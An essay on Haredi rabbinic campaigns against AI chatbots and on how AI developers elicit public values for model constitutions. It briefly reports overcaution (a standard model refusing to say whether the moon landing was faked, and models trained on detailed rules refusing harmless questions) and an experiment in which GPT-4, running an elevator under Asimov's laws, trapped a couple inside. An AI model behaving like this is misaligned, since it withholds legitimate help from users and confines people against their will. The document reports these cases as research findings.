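Rabbis began to ban AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that within one spring most Hasidic communities around New York had banned it completely, and that two filtering companies blocked AI websites until they could find a way to filter them. But computer filters could not stop people from calling or texting an AI service, which they could now do from the basic phones that Haredi leaders had approved because they lacked a browser. Some Amish people in Ohio were using AI this way.

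On 4 January 2026 Elya Ber Wachtfogel, the head of a yeshiva (a school for Talmud study) in South Fallsburg, New York, brought leading rabbis together in Lakewood, New Jersey. They included the heads of more than a dozen yeshivas and elders of four Hasidic dynasties. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* lists the resolutions:

- The communities would hold a day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for people who could not manage a full one.
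- On that day, schools and yeshivas would warn about AI and set firm limits meant to end its use, especially by call or text.
- They would promote phones and phone lines that block AI services.

The rabbis at Lakewood were at least as concerned about people talking to chatbots as about pornography and heresy, the older worries about the internet. One of them told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot agreeing with them will not cope with friction at home. The rabbis also objected to using AI in Torah study, because the effort of working out a question is part of the religious duty.

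Some Haredim made fun of the meeting online. Readers argued about it in the comments under The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*, which covered a follow-up meeting later that week. One asked how rabbis could rule on a technology they had never used. Another replied that rabbis who never went to medical school rule on medicine by asking doctors. A third wanted the rabbis to refuse donations from businesses that use AI, to prove they were serious. Anonymous comments don't show what the majority thinks, but they let dissenters speak in a community where doing so openly can be risky. The Haredi leader Keene quoted at greatest length would not give his name because he feared damaging his relationships.

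### After Lakewood

The fast had no date as of the follow-up meeting. In *The Jewish Case Against AI*, Byron (2026) wrote in October that the rabbis had "planned" one, but she did not report that it had taken place. She added that the January decisions did not bind all Haredim and that other groups argued AI had kosher uses.

The other resolutions had more visible results. Lakewood Alerts' *5,000+ Bochurim Pack Lakewood High School Gym For Landmark AI Asifa* describes a later gathering of about 5,000 yeshiva students, which followed meetings for rabbis and teachers and one for thousands of women. In practice, the campaign was mainly against AI on phones. By 20 February, Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter that a phone company sponsors for Orthodox educators, could cite a list of phones that blocked chatbots. It told schools that blocking a few core telephone numbers would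 deal with most of the problem. Some readers used AI at the office and could not see the harm. The newsletter replied that a tool for particular tasks is different from a chatbot that becomes a child's only window on the world.

Elsewhere, a ruling that sounded absolute still allowed some use of AI for work. In February the rabbis of the Gur dynasty "absolutely" forbade any interaction with AI, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Spiriton's *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (2026), followers could not converse with a chatbot even to earn a living, but they could use filtered tools that produce technical results without free conversation, under the guidance of an oversight centre.

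In May a Satmar rebbe told his followers to avoid any device that could reach AI, including kosher phones. He said earlier generations had kept computers and videos out of the house, but "this time there is no such solution". He also required anyone who knew of a person using AI to inform that person's institution, Israel National News reports. Rabbi Pinchas Erlanger said at a meeting in Tiberias in August that permission to use filtered internet for work did not cover news, shopping or entertainment, Channel 7 reported.

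Other Orthodox organisations concluded that people would use AI anyway. Student (2026) said that bans work for some communities but others will not accept one, and that people were already asking ChatGPT questions about halakha. His employer, the Orthodox Union, had therefore built a chatbot that draws on recorded Torah lectures and tells users to ask a rabbi. In September Guard Your Eyes, a group that helps Orthodox Jews avoid pornography, advertised an AI adviser in The Yeshiva World's *Ask It Anything* (2026). Callers could reach it from any phone, the kind of access the Lakewood rabbis had tried to block.

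None of these reports measures whether the use of AI fell. Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University informally surveyed ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States in 2025, before the Lakewood meeting. NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, reports that 94 per cent of her respondents used AI at least once a week and that two-thirds asked it about halakha. An informal survey may attract people who already use AI, so these figures may not hold for the whole community. The founder of the Technology Awareness Group, which filters devices for Haredi Jews, admitted that it could not yet control AI effectively. Spiriton's colleagues tested a computer with the strictest filter in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel, and within minutes got the chatbot to discuss sexual orientation and the existence of God.

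### What conduct reveals about values

People's conduct shows how a rule burdens them, which they may not mention or even know when asked for their opinion. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative Haredi community in Israel, told Spiriton that several friends had removed their strict filters because the filters interfered with work. Those friends might well have said in a survey that they approved of filtering. Byron quotes Keene on what this means for rabbis: "You have to create rules that people will follow".

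People also act on doubts they would not voice. A young woman named Malki told Spiriton that she asked a chatbot about life outside her Hasidic community before she left it. She had not dared to contact the organisations that help people leave, because she had grown up thinking of them as monsters. A meeting or poll inside the community would probably not have recorded her view.

But the same conduct can have several causes. A man with a forbidden smartphone may reject the rule, need the phone for his job, or agree with the rule and give in to temptation. Only he can explain which. A rabbi might reconsider the rule in the first case, make an exception in the second and offer a filter in the third. NEWSru.co.il describes a customer in Brooklyn who asked a technician to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp on his phone. A record of the customer's past use would not have shown that he wanted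 it removed.

People's stated opinions also include their hopes for others. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi in Israel who strongly opposes AI, told Spiriton that two of his daughters use it in their jobs, in graphic design and accounting. Their use of AI shows that it is useful at work. It doesn't show whether he is right to object that people will stop consulting rabbis and, when a chatbot lists several opinions, choose whichever is easiest.

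Penalties make both members' stated opinions and their conduct less reliable as evidence of what they value. Parents who must sign a declaration to keep a child in school will sign it, and may also hide a phone. An Amish member who obeys a ban on a device may agree with it, or may obey only because members who break it could be shunned. Conduct is better evidence where nobody is checking, as with Catholic couples and contraception, but there an authority can learn about it only by asking.

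## How AI developers gather values from the public

To learn what the public values, AI developers have mostly asked people for their opinions instead of studying their conduct. They recruit participants through survey companies, so participants don't risk being shunned for a frank answer, but they also face no consequences for a careless one. Some may never use the chatbot they are helping to shape. Since 2023, developers and researchers have asked people for general rules, for the values behind their own choices, and for rankings of particular chatbot answers.

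### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation, asked Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

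A sample of a thousand adults contains hardly anyone from a small community. The Amish make up roughly one in 800 Americans, and many of them are children, so the sample would include one Amish person at best.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.

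Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed one statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Many models can now send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity is a practical question.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis places every participant on a two-dimensional map, using a statistical method that finds the directions in which their votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together, and Polis divides them into two to five opinion groups. The groups depend only on the votes, so members of one religion may be spread across several. In this case Polis found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

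Huang and colleagues chose statements by their group-aware consensus, a score that ranks a statement highly only if every opinion group tends to agree with it. For a statement *s*, the score is

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over every group *g* in *G*.

Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and ∏ means that the probabilities for all the groups are multiplied together. P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with *s*. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, estimate it as

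P(agree | *g*, *s*) = (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*),

where *A* is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement and *N* is the number who voted on it at all, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. They are useful because each participant sees only some of the statements. If just two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agreed, the formula gives 3/4 instead of certainty, and if nobody has voted it gives 1/2.

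Suppose Polis finds one group of 700 people and another of 300. In the larger group, 95 per cent agree that a chatbot should make jokes, but only 35 per cent of the smaller group do. In both groups, 72 per cent agree that it should admit its mistakes. A simple vote would put jokes ahead, by 77 per cent to 72. Group-aware consensus multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which puts admitting mistakes ahead, by about 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72) to 0.33 (0.95 × 0.35).

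Neither statement would have reached the public constitution. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution so that the unchanged training method would be more likely to work. This set the cut-off at 0.723, which two groups equally in favour would reach if about 85 per cent of each agreed. Five groups with the same level of support would score only 0.44, so a cut-off chosen for one exercise means little in another with a different number of groups.

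The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

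On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the models scored within half a percentage point of each other. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

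In a comparison with American opinion surveys, the public's model matched the views of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model trained on the public's rules can match the public's opinions less closely.

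The experiment gave the model no rule for what to do when two principles conflict. One principle in the public constitution discourages giving information without high confidence that it is valid, while one of the starting statements was that the AI should be as helpful as possible. Someone with a rare illness that doctors barely understand might want an uncertain answer rather than none. Participants voted on each statement separately, so their votes do not show how they would have weighed the two.

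### Interviews and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that statements with broad support are often too vague to guide a model. Their example from the public constitution is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". They also point out that two people can agree with the same statement for different reasons. With support from OpenAI, they developed moral graph elicitation, which asks people about choices they have made.

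They tried it on 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The process then had four steps:

1. **Interview.** A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what an AI should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time when they acted on that belief, and what they paid attention to. Boyd, in The New Atlantis, describes a woman who began with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and went on to explain how reading the Bible made her more confident in her decisions.
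2. **Value card.** The chatbot summarises what the person pays attention to on a card, which they can correct. The card leaves out purely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but only the wish for a place where they can talk intimately counts as a value.
3. **Comparison.** GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to another in a particular situation. Other participants say whether that person became wiser. A wiser value is one that makes the old value unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it against other concerns.
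4. **Graph.** If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. They rank the values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, in which an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than one from an obscure value.

The process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants took about 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a card. 89 per cent said the process had represented them well, and the same share thought their own value's final position was fair, even if others had voted a different value wiser. Participants also rated the process above two Polis exercises that Klingefjord and colleagues ran for comparison.

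The ranking is supposed to favor values held by knowledgeable people without anyone choosing experts in advance. The evidence that it does is limited to one value on the abortion question. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which meant helping the girl make her own informed choice. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. The evidence also depends on treating experience of the decision as expertise, and a Catholic bishop would deny that having considered an abortion gives someone special insight into whether it is right.

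A more general worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Boyd mentions one comparison between "religious adherence" and the more flexible "faith-anchored personal growth". Some believers would call a move from the first to the second a loss of faith. Showing other participants an equally well-written story about the opposite move would test how much of the agreement came from the writing.

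Boyd thinks the method is probably the best proposal so far for an ethics that includes everyone, but he objects that whoever sets the options still holds the power. In this paper, Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph but did not train a model on it, so the high ratings apply to the process and not to any chatbot's behaviour.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

In its 2025 study of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked participants to compare finished answers, much as raters do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than to state rules or values. According to OpenAI, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

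OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty and fairness. Participants disagreed with the ranking most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects participants' views. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with participants half the time. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The company also chose the requests, and a different set might have produced more disagreement.

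OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into amendments. In the first, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed. However, the second approach would not work for a million participants, because no researcher could read all their responses.

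OpenAI then reviewed the proposals from both approaches internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on an AI news site, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. Reviewers also considered dangers that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. A participant may reasonably approve of a chatbot writing a persuasive leaflet for one voter without wanting a campaign to have a million, each written for a different person.

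The review weakened public input where it would have had the most effect. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules high in the document's hierarchy, especially rules that apply to its whole platform. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say if the company had misunderstood them. The study focused on preferences that most participants shared and left for later the question of how to handle disagreements.

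### One chatbot for people who disagree

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). An average works for some things, such as the length of an answer, but it works badly for abortion because the midpoint between two moral views may be a position nobody holds.

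The three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined in 2024 are alternatives to an average: presenting all the reasonable answers (Overton), adopting a requested perspective (steerable) and matching a population's spread of answers (distributional). Sorensen and colleagues also proposed ways to test for each kind:

- **Overton.** Researchers survey people, group similar answers together and drop those with too little support. An answer can count as reasonable because the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or because a significant part of the population agrees with it. The test is how many of the reasonable answers a reply includes, and whether it adds unreasonable ones.
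- **Steerable.** Human judges, or a model trained for the purpose, decide whether each reply follows from the requested perspective.
- **Distributional.** Researchers compare how often the model gives each answer with how often people do. If 60 per cent of adults would refuse a twelve-year-old a smartphone and a model says no 95 times in 100, it fails, even though it has picked the most popular answer.

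Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard alignment training, which favours the majority's preferred answer, makes models worse on the distributional test. Later work has concentrated on building pluralistic models. Modular Pluralism (2024) used a separate model for each community and another to combine their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) explains that the combining step needs weights, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. For steerable pluralism, researchers have developed methods that learn a user's or group's preferences from little information, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

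The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. It identifies an opportunity to apply the Overton approach to a particular group, which would let a user ask for the full range of views within one community. An Orthodox Jew who asks about riding a Sabbath elevator would want to know that some rabbis permit it, some permit only riding up and some forbid it, but would have little use for the general public's opinions. A model trained to give "the Orthodox view" might mention only one of the rabbis' positions.

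Participants in the moral graph study agreed that it is wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints, so people do not always want a full range of views. A developer who followed this public input would build a less Overton-pluralistic chatbot.

### Who decides now

The public has advised on the values of AI models, but the companies still decide. In 2023, Huang and colleagues wrote that a small number of developers mainly set these values, with little opportunity for the public to contribute. Anthropic has since asked more people, but it chooses whom to ask and what to accept. It wrote Claude's current constitution, published in January 2026, after seeking comments from people in different fields and traditions, rather than by selecting statements that a sample of the public had voted for.

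OpenAI similarly treats public input as one source among several for the Model Spec. It reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models are to serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company presents studies like the 2025 one as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but participants do not get a vote on the text.

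### Anthropic's talks with religious groups

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025. About 15 Christian leaders and scholars met with the company in San Francisco in late March 2026. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build technology, counts more than a dozen such meetings.

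These meetings differed from a survey because Anthropic mainly asked the scholars and clergy how good character forms, rather than which answers a chatbot should give. It also asked how character becomes firm enough to withstand pressure, for instance when a user wants flattery. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended, told Scientific American that the company knows it cannot write a rule for every case and so hopes to give the model a general disposition towards good behaviour.

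Elizabeth Dias, who interviewed Olah and 20 of the thinkers involved, reports that Anthropic also wanted to use the talks to raise the possibility that its models are conscious (*Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026, first published in the New York Times). Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, noticed over dinner that his hosts were "relating to it like a conscious being". Many participants arrived sceptical and left ready to take the question seriously. The company was therefore trying to influence its guests' views as well as learn from them, whereas an opinion survey is supposed to avoid influencing respondents.

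At least one meeting led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation told Anthropic that a mentor can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to when pressed to act against one's values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, Claude showed markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests.

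Anthropic gave no figures when it announced this in May 2026, and it had not yet determined whether the reminder itself helped or only the pause. Testing a tool that interrupted Claude in the same way but returned an irrelevant sentence would help to separate the two. If the pause accounted for most of the benefit, the scholars would still have prompted a useful discovery, but it would provide little evidence about conscience.

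### The Faith-AI Covenant

Other consultations aim to set common rules for the whole industry. In spring 2026 representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met religious leaders in New York for the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion in a quest to create ethical AI* reports that the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, which works against extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable. The religious groups represented included the Baha'i International Community, the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and several Christian churches. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

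Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British politician who helps lead the initiative, wants it to produce principles that companies will follow. She argues that regulation cannot keep up with AI and that religious leaders have experience guiding people's moral lives. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities. Those differences make shared principles harder to write, and wording that everyone can sign may have the same vagueness that Klingefjord and colleagues found in the public constitution.

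### Whether the talks are for show

Critics suspect companies of "ethics washing", or using the moral reputation of religion to improve their own. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that the talks are "at best" a distraction. She thinks companies once hoped to find universal ethical principles, learned that there were none, and are now trying to use religion to deal with ambiguous cases. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that discussing how to make these systems good takes for granted that companies should build them.

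Participants disagree about the motive. Green told Scientific American that the effort seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, found Anthropic's questions genuine, according to the Cosmos Institute, though a year earlier she would not have called it a company that cared about religious ethics. Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, thinks the talks are partly public relations but also reflect a belated sense of moral obligation and, among some staff, honest questioning.

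Sincere people can still make decisions that suit their employer. Olah (2026) acknowledged this at the Vatican, in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics who would say when the companies were failing. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, suggests it may make more sense to judge what companies do, whatever their intentions. By that standard, the reminder tool is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, since the company changed something and tested it. Green said of his own meeting that participants were unsure what would happen with the information.

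Secrecy makes Véliz's standard hard to apply. Anthropic had many of its guests sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, and required them to keep important parts of many conversations confidential. Privacy can make people more candid, and Pho (2026) reports in *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* that clergy who met at the University of San Francisco also discussed AI behind closed doors. But outsiders who don't know what Anthropic's guests advised can't tell whether the company followed the advice, and the guests may not be free to say.

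The Cosmos Institute accepts that Anthropic is sincere but objects to what it asked. Anthropic consulted religious traditions, which know how to form people, about forming Claude. The institute's objection is that the company did not ask as seriously what happens to users who hand over more and more of their judgment to a chatbot. When the institute's writer asked Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, Clark said the company had not measured that.

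## What value elicitation for AI could borrow

Anthropic mostly asked its religious guests how good character forms, but it could also have asked how their traditions reach decisions. Four of their practices would change how a developer writes a collective constitution: ruling on particular cases, recording dissent, trying a technology before settling on a rule, and separating experts' findings from the value judgment. Researchers have already published versions of most of these, though they usually cite courts as their model rather than religious bodies. The remaining suggestions are untested inferences from the religious procedures.

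### Reasoned cases beside general principles

When Rabbi David let a kibbutz telephone a vet on the Sabbath, he decided one case and gave reasons that other rabbis could apply to later cases. The public constitution of 2023 contains only general principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes some of them as too vague to follow, such as the instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response. Participants also proposed principles that conflict. One was that AI should accept people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, and another was that developers should not train it on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A legislature's debates can help a judge work out what a law was for, but a model that applies an AI constitution has no comparable record.

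Even a rule that sounds clear can go wrong. He, Nadeem and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The model received news that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. Infection and confinement are both harms, and Asimov's law does not rank them.

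The same team found that rewriting ambiguous rules, or telling a panel of AI judges how to interpret them, made the judges agree more often about whether a response followed a rule. They tested both methods on 5,000 real-world scenarios. But judges can agree on a reading that the public never intended. If participants decided some cases themselves, the developer would know more about what they meant.

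*Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes adding test cases to the Polis process. If a participant voted for fairness, for example, a language model would write situations that test the principle, such as a teacher asking a chatbot whether to raise a sick pupil's mark. The participant would choose a response and explain the choice. Someone who had voted for compassion might see the same situation, and both might say that the pupil should get more time but not a higher mark. The developer could then rely on that answer even though the two reached it from different principles. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it an incompletely theorized agreement. Cases in which two principles conflict would also show which one participants think should take priority. The finished constitution would include a few decided cases with each principle.

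Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, developed a way to collect cases on a larger scale, with legal advice as the example. They gathered 33 questions, many from an internet forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data asked for a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified facts that would change what a chatbot should say, such as whether any of the players were children. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions with those facts changed. In the last step, members of the public rate possible replies, from a refusal to a detailed answer. Feng and colleagues trace the method to casuistry, the case-by-case moral reasoning of theologians and lawyers from the fourteenth to the seventeenth century.

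Their paper describes a process but does not train a model with it. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) tests the underlying idea. People and language models tried to reproduce how five groups had judged online comments. The groups were three Reddit communities and two sets of people who had rated how toxic posts were. Some judges worked from written rules and others from earlier decisions on similar comments. For four of the five groups, earlier decisions made people more accurate by 16 to 23 percentage points, and models by 21 to 33.

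Among the human judges, this gain depended on treating the earlier decisions as binding. When they read the same decisions but judged freely, they did no better than people with written rules, except for one Reddit community. So a developer who adds a few examples under each principle may gain little unless the model has to follow the examples. The experiment measured accuracy by how well judgments matched a group's past decisions, so higher accuracy is no evidence that those decisions were wise.

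Cases may also help people agree on rules. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) had students in two university classes write policies on the use of AI in their coursework. Some students used a website that linked each policy to cases they could discuss and vote on, and others used a version without this support. In the first class, 14 of the 19 policies written with cases won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 in the other group. In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. One draft policy allowed students to brainstorm projects with AI as long as the ideas were ultimately their own. Another student added a case that the draft seemed to forbid but most classmates wanted to allow, and someone then revised the wording.

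The policies written this way were also longer and more repetitive, and students from outside the classes did not rate them significantly higher. A constitution for a chatbot covers far more than coursework, so it could easily end up with too many cases for anyone to read.

Models may do better with cases than with long rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of two small open models on detailed safety rules and another on brief rules with illustrative cases. The versions trained with cases helped less with harmful requests and more with safe ones. Detailed rules seemed to make models react to alarming words even in harmless questions, such as how to "eliminate jobs" at a company. However, the versions trained with cases also had shorter rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cases contributed.

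The main difficulty with cases is that any two are alike in some ways and different in others. Rabbis all accept the Talmud's case of the jars of water, but they disagree about what made that act permissible, and therefore about the KosherSwitch. Caputo objects to letting experts choose which facts to vary, because the experts then decide what matters before the public can. For example, the questions won't test whether disability matters if no lawyer in the workshop thinks of it.

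Caputo would have a model generate the variations from participants' own principles, but that leaves much of the choice of variations to the model. His suggestion that participants also explain their decisions is more helpful. If most of them say the sick pupil should get more time because she missed lessons, the developer knows which fact to look for in the next case, and critics can challenge that reason.

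### Recorded dissent and more than one valid answer

Reasons are also worth keeping when they fail to persuade. Arthur Neulander's argument about electricity lost in the Conservative committee in 1950, but it was still on record in 2012, when Nevins built on it. The public constitution includes only statements that won enough support in both opinion groups. Caputo points out that these groups disagreed strongly about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good above individual rights. Neither side's view was likely to be included, so someone who reads only the constitution would not know about these disagreements.

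*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that would keep such disputes in the text. It is meant for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Each provision is labelled settled if discussion leads to agreement, contested if people still disagree in good faith, or underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for instance because the model will operate under several countries' laws.

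In the design by Beltoft and colleagues, a contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a note of who proposed each and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives an informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The same people draft every wording, so that nobody can weaken the minority's position by writing it badly. Beltoft and colleagues cite the dissenting opinions of constitutional courts as a precedent, but they give minority wordings the same standing as the main one. Their design is therefore more like the Conservative committee, where a rabbi may follow either of two approved papers.

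A developer still has to decide how much support a view needs, and different rules give different results. Suppose 100 people vote, 80 in opinion group A and 20 in group B. Proposal 1 would let a chatbot joke about religion, and 90 per cent of group A but only 30 per cent of group B support it. Proposal 2 would have the chatbot suggest talking to clergy when a bereaved user mentions a faith, and 70 per cent of each group support it. Everyone who doesn't support a proposal supports its opposite.

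| Rule | Proposal 1 (78 for, 22 against) | Proposal 2 (70 for, 30 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | Ranked first | Ranked second |
| Group-aware consensus, with Polis smoothing | Ranked second (about 0.28) | Ranked first (about 0.47) |
| Six votes in 25, or 24 in 100 | Adopted, but its opposite fails | Adopted, and so is its opposite |
| Near-unanimity | Not adopted | Not adopted |

Applying the Conservative committee's threshold to a public vote is only illustrative, because the committee's voters are rabbis who have discussed the papers at length, and some vote for both sides. But the example shows that a low threshold, though it protects a large minority, doesn't protect a small community. Group B has 20 members, so it could never reach 24 votes without help from group A. The criteria of Beltoft and colleagues would work better here, because they depend on whether a disagreement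 belongs to a group, and 14 of the 20 people in group B reject proposal 1.

Requiring near-unanimity prevents either group from imposing its view. When an Amish district cannot agree, it keeps its existing custom, but a new chatbot has none, so without agreement it would reply however its training happened to shape its replies.

The model must also be able to use a constitution that contains several answers. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present the range of positions, follow the main wording unless an organisation chooses a minority one, or refer the matter to a human. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*, the rabbi and philosopher Zohar Atkins imagined something similar to the first option, a "Talmudic AI" that offers counterarguments or several perspectives, whereas most chatbots tell users they are right.

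Developers can train a model to do this. The small model in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* did better than the earlier Modular Pluralism system. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model can look more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports. If people hold four views on a question and the model lists those four plus four others, its coverage is perfect but only half of its list is valid. Recorded minority wordings could help by giving developers a list of views that people really hold.

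Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure only in a simulation. In each round, some of 1,000 imaginary citizens proposed provisions or challenged existing ones, and a committee of 50, half of them developers, made the decisions. Some citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted. The committee reliably kept these below a tenth of the constitution as long as no more than 55 per cent of citizens acted in bad faith. This result assumes that the developers on the committee always act in good faith, which many critics of AI companies would not accept. Even when every citizen was honest, the committee fell behind and finished with about 465 items waiting.

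Many people will worry that a constitution full of contested provisions gives a model too little guidance. A Conservative Jew can ask her rabbi for advice when two approved papers on electric cars disagree, but a chatbot user may have nobody to ask. Beltoft and colleagues reply that most provisions should remain settled, because anyone who wants a provision labelled as contested has to show that it meets the criteria.

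Some questions also need a single answer in practice. A chatbot can joke about religion with one user and not with another. But if it reports a suspected crime, it affects someone outside the conversation who did not choose the setting. The developer then has to pick one rule, though it can still record the dissent. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls this kind of decision a provisional consensus, which people can act on now while the reasons for it, the objections and the way to change it stay on record.

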